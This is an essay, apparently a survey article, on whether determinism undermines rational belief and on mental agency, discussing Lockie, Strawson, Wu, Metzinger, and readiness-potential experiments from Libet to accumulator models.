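1. If determinism is true, earlier causes fully explain why Nora believes it.
2. If earlier causes fully explain her belief, her reasons play no part in producing it.
3. If her reasons play no part in producing her belief, she does not hold it rationally.
4. Therefore, if determinism is true, Nora does not believe it rationally.

Step 2 is the doubtful step. Lucas's Marxist has a problem because he thinks that class interests, rather than evidence, produce beliefs. Determinism does not imply anything similar, because Nora's evidence can be among the earlier causes of her belief.

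A reader who commented on Lockie's essay gave the example of a calculator, whose construction both determines its answers and makes them correct. A program that checks whether arguments are valid is a more detailed example. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The program tries every combination of true and false for the argument's component statements, and prints "invalid" if any combination makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. Otherwise it prints "valid".

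| It is raining | The street is wet | If it is raining, the street is wet |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

Suppose the premises are "If it is raining, the street is wet" and "It is raining", and the conclusion is "The street is wet". Both premises are true only in the top row, where the conclusion is also true, so the program prints "valid". If the second premise is instead "The street is wet" and the conclusion is "It is raining", both premises are also true in the third row, where it is not raining, so the program prints "invalid".

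When a program checks an argument, its code and input determine every step, but the result still depends on whether the argument is valid. A broken copy that always prints "valid" would be just as determined, but only the working program would have printed something else if the argument had been invalid. People can differ in the same way. Nora, who believes in determinism, may be someone who would give it up if a physicist showed her a flaw in Bohm's theory, or someone who would go on believing it regardless.

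Leo could reply that the program understands nothing and follows logic only because its programmers reasoned. That may be right, but the example only has to show that determined steps can follow valid logic. A person who reasons must also understand that her premises support her conclusion, and Leo has not explained why understanding should require indeterminism. Random misfires in the program's circuits would only make it worse at checking arguments.

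He could also reply that the circuits produce the result without any contribution from validity. Chevarie-Cossette calls the corresponding worry about people the "exclusion concern". If physical events fully account for what people do, their beliefs and reasons seem to have no effects. Karl Popper argued on such grounds that if physical determinism is true, people who think logical force persuaded them of it are deceiving themselves. Chevarie-Cossette agrees that nobody could believe rationally if natural events rather than reasons produced all beliefs, and he advises free will sceptics not to rest their case on that claim.

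He also thinks it is not enough to reply, as A. J. Ayer and Susan Wolf did, that a belief can be both caused and justified. Someone may believe that Italian is the most beautiful language because he spent time in Italy, and also have a good argument that it is. If the argument had no influence on him, it is not his reason for believing it.

A full defence of Nora's reasoning therefore has to explain how reasons can be causes. Libertarians face this problem too. Even if some neurons fired by chance, beliefs could still have no effect on what people do. The problem comes from the idea that physical events account for everything people do, which determinism does not imply.

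### The Big Bang and the sources of belief

Lockie, a libertarian, has written the fullest recent defence of the self-defeat argument. Lockie (2018), in *Free will and epistemology*, calls it a "transcendental" argument, meaning that it tries to show that his opponents must presuppose what they deny. Kearns, in a review also titled *Free Will and Epistemology*, identifies four such arguments in the book. The one closest to Lucas's concerns the source of beliefs:

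1. A determinist is justified only if something that justifies her belief, such as evidence, helps to determine it.
2. If determinism is true, the Big Bang and the laws of nature entirely determine her belief.
3. At the time of the Big Bang, nothing existed that could justify a belief.
4. Therefore, if determinism is true, no determinist is justified in believing it.

Kearns finds "entirely determine" ambiguous. If it means that the Big Bang and the laws were *sufficient* for Nora's belief, step 2 is true, but later events may also have been sufficient for that belief. A lecture she heard last week could both cause her belief and justify it. If "entirely determine" means that *nothing else* determined her belief, the conclusion follows, but determinism does not imply step 2.

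Free will sceptics face a related objection. They often say that nobody deserves blame because nobody is the ultimate source of their actions. By the same reasoning, it seems that nobody is the ultimate source of their beliefs, but a rational belief has to rest on the believer's own reasons. In Chevarie-Cossette's example, a detective would be irrational to conclude from an earring in the room that the killer was a woman if he did not believe the earring was there.

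Chevarie-Cossette replies that the objection uses "source" in two senses. According to the sceptic, a person is responsible for an act only if she is responsible for what determined it, and this leads to a regress. Justification need not work like that. Some philosophers think justification can start from self-evident reasons, and others think beliefs can justify one another by fitting together. Neither view involves determinism. Sceptics must therefore admit that people believe and act for their own reasons, and explain why responsibility requires more.

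A neutral account of inference can use this weaker sense of ownership. On one such account, Nora inferred determinism if her taking the premises to support it caused her belief in the right way, and if she would have responded to any flaws in them. Like the causal theory, this account has difficulty explaining "in the right way", but libertarians and determinists can both apply it. The remaining arguments are meant to show that it omits the duties of a thinker.

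### From "should" to "can"

Michael Huemer's *A proof of free will* defends the "minimal free will thesis", that at least sometimes someone has more than one course of action that he can perform. Unlike the argument about the Big Bang, it is meant to show that determinism, understood as ruling out this thesis, is false. It has four premises:

1. On the subject of free will, people should refrain from believing falsehoods.
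2. Whatever people should do, they can do.
3. If determinism is true, people do whatever they can do.
4. Huemer believes the minimal free will thesis.

It follows from 1 and 2 that people can refrain from believing falsehoods about free will. By 3, if determinism is true, they do refrain, so the minimal free will thesis, which Huemer believes, must be true. But determinism rules out that thesis, so determinism must be false.

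Compatibilists will reject premise 3, since they think that people in a deterministic world can do things they do not do. An incompatibilist determinist has to reject premise 1 or 2. She has reason to be suspicious of the argument, because it does not depend on anything specific to free will. If people should refrain from believing falsehoods about any subject, the same argument implies that nobody in a deterministic world has any false beliefs, even about the weather.

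Huemer defends premise 1 as a presupposition of rational thought, and points out that anyone who dislikes the conclusion of a valid argument can always reject a premise. But Nora can reject premise 1 for another reason. Rational thought may presuppose only that false beliefs are *incorrect*, which does not imply that the believer could have done better. A child's answer to a sum can be incorrect even if the child could not have got it right. Huemer thinks that every "should" implies "can". If he is right, Nora can describe the standard without using "should".

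### Lockie's argument from intellectual duty

Lockie's main argument also relies on "ought implies can". It uses a conception of justification on which a person is justified if she has done her intellectual duty as she sees it. *Determinism and Judgment* (Zanetti, 2019) quotes Lockie's example of a lazy detective who fails to seal a crime scene promptly, contaminates DNA evidence and barely studies the witness statements. The detective then sincerely believes a certain suspect is guilty. Lockie accepts that people do not directly control their beliefs, so he considers the detective unjustified because of how he conducted the inquiry, not because he failed to choose a different belief.

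Zanetti sets out the argument in steps:

1. If determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise.
2. Nobody is unjustified unless they were able to reason otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is unjustified.
4. If nobody can be unjustified, nobody can be justified either.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody is justified in believing it.

The calculator example does not refute this argument, because Lockie does not think that all epistemic standards involve duty. Kearns explains that, for Lockie, rationality requires free agency but knowledge does not. Nora might therefore know that determinism is true and still lack the kind of justification that comes from having reasoned as she should.

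The two remaining arguments in Kearns's list apply the same ideas to conduct. According to one, there are no moral obligations in a deterministic world because nobody can do anything except what they do. According to the other, all deliberate activity is an attempt to avoid or alter something, which is futile if determinism is true, so even trying to understand determinism is futile. Kearns replies that determinism does not stop people from changing objects or preventing events. He also notes that many of Lockie's arguments depend on the consequence argument, which compatibilists reject.

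### Duties one cannot neglect

Elzein and Pernu grant Lockie "ought implies can", and even an incompatibilist reading of "can", but still find a gap in the argument. Suppose Nora accepts determinism and could not have rejected it. It follows that she had no obligation to reject it. This doesn't undermine her position, since she thinks she has good reasons to accept determinism. Lockie still needs to show that she is not justified in accepting it.

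One way to close the gap is to add that "ought" implies "able *not* to", so that nobody ought to believe anything they cannot help believing. Another is to say that nobody has a duty unless they would be responsible for fulfilling it, and that responsibility requires alternatives. Elzein and Pernu reject both principles. "Ought implies can" is attractive because it seems unreasonable to demand the impossible, but it isn't unreasonable in the same way to demand the inevitable. They give several examples:

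- Most people cannot doubt that 1 + 1 = 2, but they still have an excellent reason to believe it.
- Someone who is unable to hold her hand in a flame for five minutes still ought not to do so.
- A five-year-old ought not to touch a live wire, even if she is too young to be responsible for obeying her parents.

Panagiotou takes the opposite view in a thesis defending libertarian free will, arguing that a person is subject to normative reasons only if she has access to alternatives. The example of arithmetic is a serious difficulty for this view, which implies that a person no longer has a reason to believe something if overwhelming evidence leaves her unable to doubt it.

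Lockie also connects being justified with being able to be unjustified through an analogy. He argues that someone who could not make sense of anything not being red could not use the word "red", and that "justified" would similarly lose its use if nothing could be unjustified. Elzein and Pernu answer that determinists can understand unjustified belief by imagining a world in which determinism is false. They also say that the ability a thinker needs is to tell strong evidence from weak, and that she can have it even if she is incapable of believing anything on weak evidence.

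Chevarie-Cossette develops a version of the argument that allows rational people to be unable to believe otherwise on a particular occasion:

1. If nobody can ever do or believe otherwise, there are no obligations.
2. If there are no obligations, nobody believes irrationally.
3. If nobody believes irrationally, nobody believes rationally.

He supports step 1 by arguing that "ought implies can" would oblige people to do only what they do anyway, which makes sense only for saints. He supports step 3 with a comparison to toddlers and animals, whom we naturally regard as neither rational nor irrational. He concludes that free will sceptics must either accept that people may be able to do otherwise or give up "ought implies can", and he thinks both options have serious drawbacks.

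Step 2 is open to question. Chevarie-Cossette borrows the example of a man in a tinfoil hat who cannot stop believing contradictions but still seems irrational. A sceptic could say that the man breaks a rule of rationality, much as a dean breaks a professional rule by missing a meeting after a car crash, and that such rules do not imply that one can follow them. Chevarie-Cossette resists this comparison because having true beliefs, unlike following etiquette or similar rules, generally matters for its own sake.

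However, something can matter even if nobody is obliged to achieve it. Health, for example, matters to a patient who cannot recover. Nora can therefore say that the man's irrationality is his failure to respond to evidence and logic, and that this is a real defect, without saying that he had a duty he could have fulfilled. Her world then contains both rational and irrational beliefs, even if nobody in it could have believed otherwise.

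### Whether judging presupposes duties

Zanetti argues that Nora can also assess her own belief without relying on intellectual duties. To show that Nora contradicts herself, Lockie needs the premise that judging determinism to be true commits her to the existence of such duties. Zanetti proposes that judging one thing commits a person to another only if she could not rationally make the judgement while rejecting the other thing or remaining undecided about it.

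Nora could not rationally judge both that determinism is true and that she has no evidence for it, so her judgement commits her to having evidence. She also could not rationally think that she had been careless, because she might then have missed something. But she can consistently believe that she was careful and deny that she had a *duty* to be careful. Likewise, she can judge that determinism is true without thinking that she ought to. Lockie could hardly insist on a duty to believe, since he thinks that people lack the control over their beliefs that such a duty would require.

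He does defend one fundamental duty, to aim at truth. He argues that nobody could justify abandoning it, because anyone who recommends giving up every "ought" must think that people *ought* to do so. Zanetti replies that an archer can aim at the centre of a target without thinking that she is obliged to, and that a philosopher can similarly aim at the truth because she values it.

Lockie (2019), in *Preface to this Special Issue on Free Will and Epistemology*, concedes that the obvious reply to him is to adopt a conception of justification without "oughts". He doubts that any such conception could serve every purpose of the old one, including assessing the philosopher who proposes it. He complains that critics assume a replacement is ready for use, as Paul Churchland did when he proposed replacing the everyday vocabulary of belief and desire with a framework that we "need only construct".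 Lockie had seen only the abstracts of the papers by Zanetti, Chevarie-Cossette, and Elzein and Pernu when he wrote the preface, so he was not replying to their details.

Lockie's demand is reasonable, but Nora can meet it without inventing a new framework. She can ask whether the evidence supports her theory of justification, just as she asks whether it supports determinism. To show that this is not enough, he would have to identify some part of assessing a theory that cannot be done in terms of evidence and truth.

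Zanetti thinks Lockie's argument would be unsatisfying even if it succeeded. Nora would have to presuppose free will whenever she judged anything, but her evidence might still indicate that nobody has it. Such an argument is more useful against someone who merely doubts that we have enough evidence for a belief we cannot avoid. Determinists who deny free will think they have good evidence *against* it, and showing that people cannot help presupposing it does not weaken that evidence.

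### Persuading someone who cannot help disagreeing

In another passage, which Chevarie-Cossette quotes, Epicurus also says that a determinist argues on the assumption that his opponent is himself responsible for talking nonsense. We can read this as a point about fairness. If Leo could not have believed otherwise, it may be unfair of Nora to blame him for his mistake.

Compatibilists can reject this, since they think people can be responsible even if determinism is true. If Nora is a free will sceptic, she should accept it and stop blaming Leo. She can still tell him that he is mistaken and show him why. Zanetti adds that because Nora regards her judgement as correct and well supported, she is in a sense recommending it to Leo, though not telling him that he has a duty to agree.

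Chevarie-Cossette thinks any further problem about persuasion must come from the claim that rationality requires free will, not from the presence of another person. If Nora can respond to evidence in a deterministic world, so can Leo. She has a reason to show him her evidence as long as it might change his mind, even if the past and the laws of nature already determine whether it will.

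## Thoughts that come to mind unchosen

When Nora shows Leo her evidence, he can decide to listen, but he can't decide to find it convincing. Much thinking is like this. Suppose Hannah sees a former neighbour across the street and tries to remember his name. She pictures his front door and runs through the alphabet, and after a few seconds "John" comes to mind. She tried to remember the name, but she did not choose for "John" to come to mind, and she could not have chosen that without already having the name.

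### Strawson's mental ballistics

Galen Strawson denies that believing and most other thinking are exercises of agency. In *Mental ballistics*, Strawson (2003) limits mental action to preparing the mind and directing it to a topic. A person acts when she sets her mind to a question, concentrates, or drags her attention back after it has drifted. Strawson calls these efforts "catalytic" and says that after them, "The rest is waiting, seeing if anything happens".

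He thinks that remembering, imagining, reasoning and deciding are "ballistic", meaning that they run by themselves once something has started them. Throwing a dart is an action, but the dart's entering the board is not a further action by the thrower. His argument has four steps:

1. A mental event is an action only if the thinker intentionally controls it.
2. A thinker can make a particular thought occur only by doing something else, such as concentrating, and then letting an involuntary process run.
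3. She does not intentionally control what she can bring about only in that way.
4. Therefore, the occurrence of a thought is not an action.

None of these steps depends on determinism. Even if the process that produced "John" was partly random, so that "Jim" might have come to mind given the same past and laws of nature, Hannah would still have had to wait for a name. A libertarian therefore cannot answer Strawson by denying determinism, nor can a compatibilist by showing that it is compatible with control.

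### What Strawson means by control

George Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, replies that everything depends on what "intentionally controls" means. He finds four possible meanings in Strawson's article, each of which gives a different reason for denying that Hannah controls the result:

- *Her will only specifies the result.* Hannah's intention describes what she wants, and a mechanism does the rest. Seli answers that the intention also helps to cause the result, which is already a kind of control.
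- *Her will is not sufficient for the particular result.* It produces some thought or other, but not specifically "John". Seli answers that her will is sufficient to start the process and the process is sufficient for "John", so her will is sufficient for "John" too. In the same way, turning on a washing machine is sufficient for the exact way the clothes tumble.
- *She does not know the exact result in advance.* Seli answers that this is too much to ask. Someone who already knew that 288 divided by 12 is 24 would have no need to calculate it.
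- *She produces the result only indirectly.* Seli takes this to be Strawson's main argument.

Determinism does matter to Seli's answer about sufficiency, which assumes that each stage guarantees the next. If chance plays a part in retrieving names, Hannah's will is not sufficient for her to retrieve "John". But she might still have some control, just as a doctor can cure a patient with a drug that works nine times out of ten.

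Seli objects to the demand for direct control because it would also rule out most bodily actions. When someone raises an arm, nerves and muscles work without further direction, and Strawson himself says that much bodily movement is ballistic. Seli instead distinguishes basic actions, which we do without doing anything else, from non-basic actions, which we do by doing something else. On this view, recalling the name is a non-basic action because Hannah does it by concentrating.

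Strawson's own comparison with planting trees supports this distinction. Growing a tree is something a gardener does, even though the tree's growth is not an action. Likewise, Hannah can have recalled the name even if Strawson is right that its coming to mind is not an action.

Strawson also appeals to introspection, reporting that thinking mostly feels like waiting to him. Seli suspects that Strawson's beliefs about agency may have shaped this feeling. Seli cites an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley in which a participant and a confederate of the experimenters jointly moved a cursor around a screen showing about 50 objects. Sometimes the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on an object whose name the participant had heard through headphones. Participants rated these stops as more intentional when they had heard the name one second beforehand rather than thirty. Seli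 infers that beliefs about what causes an action can affect how much it feels like one's own.

The experiment concerned hand movements, and it doesn't show that anything similar has happened to Strawson. If beliefs do shape the feeling, they could just as easily make other people feel more active than they are. Seli concludes that introspection is a poor way to settle the matter.

### Automatic and controlled at once

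Wayne Wu, in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, argues that Strawson's reasoning would abolish action altogether. Strawson allows that silently picturing key words or rehearsing the steps of an inference can be an action. But these are cases of imagining and reasoning, which he has already called ballistic. Bodily action is in the same danger, because nobody who reaches for a glass decides on the angle of each joint or the force of the grip. Wu traces the problem to three plausible claims:

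- Human activity is full of automatic processes.
- To act is to exert control.
- Whatever is automatic is not controlled.

The psychologists Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin built the last claim into their 1977 account of automatic processes, which equated control with directing attention. Psychologists gave up the claim after finding that many apparently automatic processes depend on attention. Wu keeps all three claims by treating "automatic" and "controlled" as descriptions of particular features of what someone does, so a single process can be both.

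Wu's account begins with what he calls the "Many-Many Problem". A mathematics student taking an exam has a huge number of propositions in memory and could do many things with each. She recalls an axiom of set theory and uses it in a proof, but she could have recalled a different axiom or put this one in a song. To act, she has to connect one of many inputs with one of many outputs, and her intention to solve the exam problem influences which ones she connects. Wu identifies this selection with attention, following William James, who described attention as the mind taking possession of one of several possible trains of thought. The student isn't aware of the propositions she passes over, and selecting is part of her action, not a separate step before it.

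Wu then defines his terms:

- What a person does is *controlled* in respect of a certain type of action if and only if, in doing it, she carries out a solution to the Many-Many Problem given her intention to do something of that type.
- It is *automatic* in respect of that type if and only if this is not so.
- She is *passive* if what happens is automatic in respect of every type it falls under.

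The table applies these definitions to Hannah.

| What happens | Does she intend it? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| She recalls her neighbour's name | Yes | Controlled |
| She recalls the name "John" | No. To intend this, she would already have to have the name in mind. | Automatic |
| She recalls it after four seconds | No | Automatic |
| A tune starts running through her head | No, and she intends nothing else about it either | Passive |

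The first three rows describe a single event. Strawson is right that Hannah did not control which name came to mind, but it doesn't follow that she did nothing.

Wu partly agrees with Strawson about judging and deciding. He assumes that nobody can intend to decide on a particular option, so on his view Maria's decision to keep her job was the automatic end of a controlled process of deliberation. This may concede too much. Maria could intend to decide *whether* to keep her job, just as Hannah could intend to recall a name she hadn't yet remembered. Maria's decision then seems controlled insofar as it settled that question, and automatic only insofar as it settled it in favour of staying.

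Wu defines control as the intention's role in guiding the selection. He treats the origin of the intention as a separate matter, which bears on whether the action is free, rational or moral. A psychologist could therefore apply his definitions without knowing whether determinism is true. The definitions have the same weakness as the causal theory of action, because they require the intention to constrain the selection "in the right way". Agent-causal libertarians will also object that Wu explains Hannah's action by what her intention does and gives Hannah herself no role.

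### Metzinger's mental autonomy

Hannah was trying to think of something, but thoughts also come to people who are not trying. In an example from Thomas Metzinger, a driver waiting at a red light suddenly thinks of buying tofu and bananas, and briefly stops attending to the lights. In *The myth of cognitive agency*, Metzinger (2013) classes such mind-wandering as unintentional mental *behaviour*. It may be useful, but he thinks the driver does not direct it and cannot stop it while it lasts.

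According to Metzinger, the driver has lost "mental autonomy", the ability to steer one's conscious thoughts and attention towards a goal. Its central element is a veto, similar to the one Benjamin Libet proposed for bodily movements. A mentally autonomous person can suspend or end any ongoing conscious mental process, and knows that she can, even if she never does. In *The Problem of Mental Action*, Metzinger (2017) also includes imposing rules on one's own thinking, committing to goals and following reasons, but considers the veto essential.

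Wu and Metzinger can disagree about the same person. Someone may lie awake, unable to stop trying to remember a name. She may be in control of her thinking on Wu's account, because her intention still guides what she retrieves, but Metzinger would say she lacks mental autonomy because she cannot stop.

It is less clear that the driver has lost an ability. He can turn back to the lights as soon as he notices that his mind has wandered, so he may have had the ability throughout and failed to use it, just as Jones arguably kept his general ability to decide otherwise. Metzinger could reply that the driver cannot choose to notice. He suggests that "coming to" from a daydream may be an automatic event, which people later mistake for their own doing. That is a good reason to deny that the driver could have used his veto at that moment, but we would then have to say the same of anyone who fails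 to do something because it doesn't occur to them.

Other philosophers find more agency in mind-wandering. According to *Mental actions*, a post on a philosophy blog, an episode of mind-wandering is usually not an action because it has no overall goal, but each of its components is. The post attributes changes of subject to unconscious decisions to attend to something that seems more relevant to the person's concerns. Irving and Thompson (2018), in *The Philosophy of Mind-Wandering*, define mind-wandering as "unguided thinking" and criticize definitions based on a lack of cognitive agency. Their definition seems better suited to someone who lets her mind wander on purpose, hoping to have an idea.

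### Two thirds of conscious life

Metzinger claims that people lack mental autonomy for roughly two thirds of their conscious lives. He assumes that they are awake for 16 hours a day and that their minds wander for 40 per cent of that time, or 384 minutes, which leaves 576 minutes of autonomy. He then adds conscious experience during sleep, and counts nearly all of it as lacking autonomy. People report some experience after 81.9 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams, and after 43 per cent of awakenings from other stages. From these rates, Metzinger calculates 86 minutes of experience in 105 minutes of REM sleep and 161 minutes in 375 minutes of other sleep.

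People are therefore conscious for 1,207 minutes a day and autonomous for 576 of them, or 48 per cent. On Metzinger's own figures, they lack autonomy for about half of their conscious lives, not two thirds. He says people are autonomous for 40 per cent of an average day, but that day includes hours of unconscious sleep. He calls his estimates conservative because they leave out illness, intoxication, nights of sleepless worry, and the gradual growth and loss of autonomy in childhood and old age. Including these might increase the time without autonomy, but he does not say by how much. With the same figures for sleep, people's minds would have to wander for 58 per cent of their waking time for the share to reach two thirds.

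The 40 per cent figure is the middle of a range of 30 to 50 per cent, for which Metzinger cites two studies of daily life, among other work. In 2007 Michael Kane and colleagues used handheld devices to signal 124 undergraduates eight times a day for a week, and the students reported that their thoughts had wandered from what they were doing about 30 per cent of the time. In 2010 Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults whether they were thinking about something other than what they were doing, and the adults said yes in 47 per cent of samples.

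Neither study asked people whether they could have stopped. A passenger who deliberately plans a dinner during a train journey is not thinking about the journey, but she has not lost control of her mind. Metzinger mentions a finding that up to 41 per cent of reported mind-wandering is intentional. If we subtract that share from his 40 per cent, people lack autonomy for about 39 per cent of their conscious lives. He would object to the subtraction because he thinks episodes people begin on purpose typically become unintentional as they unfold. The studies could also miss some losses of autonomy, since a person can be thinking about what she is doing and still be unable to stop.

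The percentages are doubtful. In *How pervasive is mind wandering, really?*, the psychologist Paul Seli (not the philosopher who replied to Strawson), Beaty and colleagues trace the claim that people spend 30 to 50 per cent of their waking lives mind-wandering to the same two studies. They call such simple estimates misleading. One problem is that attention can be more or less off task, but a yes-or-no question forces people to choose. Seli and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear whether a rate of 50 per cent means people were completely absorbed in other thoughts half of the time. A later review attributes to their work a conservative estimate of around 20 per cent of waking hours.

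Recent results vary just as much. *Measuring mind wandering with experience sampling during task performance* (Zanesco, Van Dam and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers commonly find people's minds wandering 30 to 50 per cent of the time. In *The brief mind wandering three-factor scale (BMW-3)*, participants answered phone prompts six times a day for a week and were off task 33.6 per cent of the time. Thinking about future tasks counted as off task. In *Mind-wandering in daily life in depressed individuals*, healthy participants reported mind-wandering on 17 per cent of prompts and participants with depression on 37 per cent. The table shows the share of conscious life that would lack autonomy at each rate if we keep Metzinger's figures for sleep and his assumption that mind-wandering always involves a loss of autonomy.

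| Waking rate of mind-wandering | Share of conscious life without autonomy |
|---|---|
| 17% (healthy participants in the depression study) | 34% |
| 33.6% (participants in the BMW-3 study) | 47% |
| 37% (participants with depression) | 50% |
| 40% (Metzinger's assumption) | 52% |
| 50% (top of the commonly reported range) | 60% |

None of these rates yields two thirds, though even the lowest yields about a third. Metzinger has a better case for his more modest point that deliberate, effortful reasoning is a poor model for conscious thought in general. He suspects philosophers adopted this model because they pride themselves on being good at such reasoning.

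### Whether spontaneous thoughts are undetermined

Metzinger (2017), in *Why is Mind Wandering Interesting for Philosophers?*, argues that mind-wandering, which psychologists often describe as "spontaneous" thought, is spontaneous only in how it seems to the person having it. He writes that treating spontaneity as an objective property would mean accepting it as "causally indeterminate" and therefore beyond the reach of standard experimental methods. He thinks it plausible that mind-wandering always has unconscious precursors in the brain. For example, a driver whose mind wanders to his shopping may have put it off earlier, and a shop sign may have reminded him of it without his realizing.

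Metzinger is right that introspection cannot show that a thought is undetermined, since people are unaware of many of the causes of their thoughts. But finding a thought's precursors would not show that it was determined, because the sign might have made the thought of shopping likely without making it certain. Scientists can still study chance events by experiment. For example, physicists measure the half-lives of radioactive elements very precisely, although on many interpretations of quantum mechanics nothing determines when a particular atom will decay. The mind-wandering studies count off-task thoughts and do not test whether the same past could have led to different ones.

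### Chance in what comes to mind

Some philosophers have suggested that the best place for the indeterminism libertarians need is in which thoughts come to mind. Libertarians who locate it in the decision itself face the objection that the decision is then a matter of luck. In 1978 Daniel Dennett described a way to avoid this objection by putting the indeterminism earlier in deliberation, and Mele developed a similar proposal in 1995. Neither is committed to the idea, because Dennett is a compatibilist and Mele is agnostic about whether free will needs indeterminism.

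Applied to Maria's decision about her job, the proposal works like this:

1. While she deliberates, various considerations come to mind. The past and the laws of nature do not fully determine which ones do, or when.
2. She dismisses those that seem irrelevant and weighs the rest.
3. She judges which option is better and decides accordingly. What has come to mind by then may fully determine both her judgement and her decision.

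Suppose Maria will resign if she remembers that a new job would let her live near her sister, and will stay otherwise. Whether she remembers depends partly on chance, so the distant past and the laws of nature do not determine what she will decide. The consequence argument therefore does not apply to her decision, even though she decides for reasons she has considered.

Mele argues that chance at this stage need not reduce a person's control. Even if determinism is true, people do not control which of their beliefs come to mind at each moment of deliberation, and compatibilists do not require them to. Strawson's observations support this part of the argument. If Maria has to wait for the thought of her sister either way, she loses no control when chance helps produce it.

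For the same reason, it is hard to see how chance could give her *more* control. If Maria had a twin in a deterministic world, whose considerations came to mind in an order that only looked random, the twin could dismiss, weigh and judge them exactly as well as Maria can. Dennett has argued that such a process would serve a deliberator just as well as real randomness. A libertarian can reply that Maria has one advantage, because nothing that happened before she began to deliberate guaranteed her decision, so nobody could have arranged it in advance by setting up the past. That difference is real, but it is only the absence of an outside influence. It leaves room for Maria's control to make a difference that the past had not already settled, but it gives her no power that her twin lacks.

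The luck objection still applies in a weaker form. Two worlds could be identical until the thought of her sister occurs to Maria in only one, and nothing about her would explain why she resigns in one world and not the other. She can reduce the effect of chance by making a list, sleeping on the decision or asking a friend what she has overlooked. But the more thorough she is, the more likely she is to think of her sister, and the less open her decision becomes. If she were certain to think of everything relevant before deciding, and those considerations determined her decision, chance could affect only the order of her thoughts.

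The proposal will not satisfy libertarians who think Maria must be able to decide either way at the moment of decision. By then, each relevant thought has either occurred to her or not, and on this proposal that may leave her only one possible decision. It will not satisfy Pereboom either, since he can say that the thought of her sister came to Maria by chance, and that she had no more control over that chance than over the distant past.

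## Deciding when to press a button in the laboratory

Maria may think about her job on and off for weeks, so it would be hard to say when her decision began. Psychologists who want to time a decision therefore study a much simpler one. Suppose Priya sits in a laboratory with her finger on a button and presses it whenever she likes. She has no reason to press at one moment rather than another.

Before running an experiment like this, researchers must decide which button presses count as voluntary, and some of their definitions already assume a view of free will. Many people nevertheless believe that such experiments have refuted free will.

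### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that a slow build-up of negative voltage over the middle of the scalp precedes movements people make at their own pace. They called it the "readiness potential". Haggard (2019), in *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*, explains that other brain activity swamps this signal in any single recording. To see it, researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

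Benjamin Libet and colleagues used the readiness potential in 1983 to investigate when decisions begin. Their participants watched a dot revolve around a clock face and moved a hand whenever they felt like it. After each movement, they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, they placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. The readiness potential typically began 500 to 1,000 milliseconds before unplanned movements, and often 1.5 seconds or more before planned ones. Even without planning, it therefore preceded the reported urge by at least 300 milliseconds. Libet concluded that the brain starts to initiate voluntary movements unconsciously.

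*Free will beyond confusion* points out that Libet took the readiness potential to reflect only the initiation of a movement, which a person might not carry out. He proposed that people can still consciously veto a movement after they feel the urge to make it, and he did not conclude that they lack free will.

People may have little time to veto a movement. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) cites evidence that people can no longer stop a movement in the last 200 milliseconds before it starts, which is roughly when Libet's participants reported the urge to move. But neither figure is precise enough to rule out a veto. People may misjudge where the dot was when they felt the urge, and someone who changes her own mind may need less time because she does not have to react to a stop signal. Libet also had to assume that a veto does not itself begin unconsciously, which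 his timings could not establish.

### Predicting the press

Later researchers tried to predict decisions from brain activity. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues put 14 participants in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and let them press a left or right button whenever they wanted. Activity up to ten seconds before the reported decision predicted which button they would choose, but with only about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

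In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from single neurons in twelve patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in starting movements, predicted a decision to move with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the time at which the patient reported making it. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, activity across the cortex predicted when mice would pull a lever for water, usually three to five seconds ahead.

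Fried's patients and the mice decided when to move, while Soon's participants also decided which button to press. A signal could predict well when Priya will press a button without giving any information about which of the two she will choose.

### A signal made of noise

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, explained the readiness potential without supposing that it begins with a decision. In their model, activity *x* accumulates in the brain, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold. In each short interval Δ*t*, *x* changes by

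(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise.

*I* is a constant push that comes from the instruction to move at some point, and *kx* is a leak that increases with *x*. Suppose *I* is 0.1, *k* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, *x* would settle at 0.2, where the push and the leak cancel out, and Priya would never press the button. She presses it only when random fluctuations carry *x* up to 0.3.

Averaging makes these fluctuations look like steady preparation. If a lake's level rose and fell slowly at random, and we averaged the records of the hours before many floods, the average would rise smoothly towards the flood, even if no particular event had started each rise. On this model, Priya's decision occurs when *x* crosses the threshold, shortly before she moves, and not when the readiness potential starts.

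The model also made a new prediction, which Schurger and colleagues confirmed in a second experiment. If people have to respond quickly to an interruption at an unpredictable moment, their fastest responses should come when *x* already happens to be high. Before these responses, a slow build-up should therefore begin ahead of the interruption, even if people were not preparing to move.

Haggard points out that the model shows how a brain *could* produce the readiness potential, not that human brains produce it that way. Another model, in which activity rises in a straight line at a speed that varies randomly each time, also explains the signal's shape and how long people wait before moving.

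Gavenas and colleagues tested whether the early part of the signal reflects a conscious intention. They asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they felt like it, unless a tone sounded first. If it did, the students had to hold still and report whether they had been preparing to move. Among the 20 students in the main analysis, the signal built up no more before the tone when they reported preparing than when they did not. It built up only when the tone came too late for them to stop. Counting those late tones as reported preparation made the signal appear linked to awareness, which may explain why some earlier studies had found a link.

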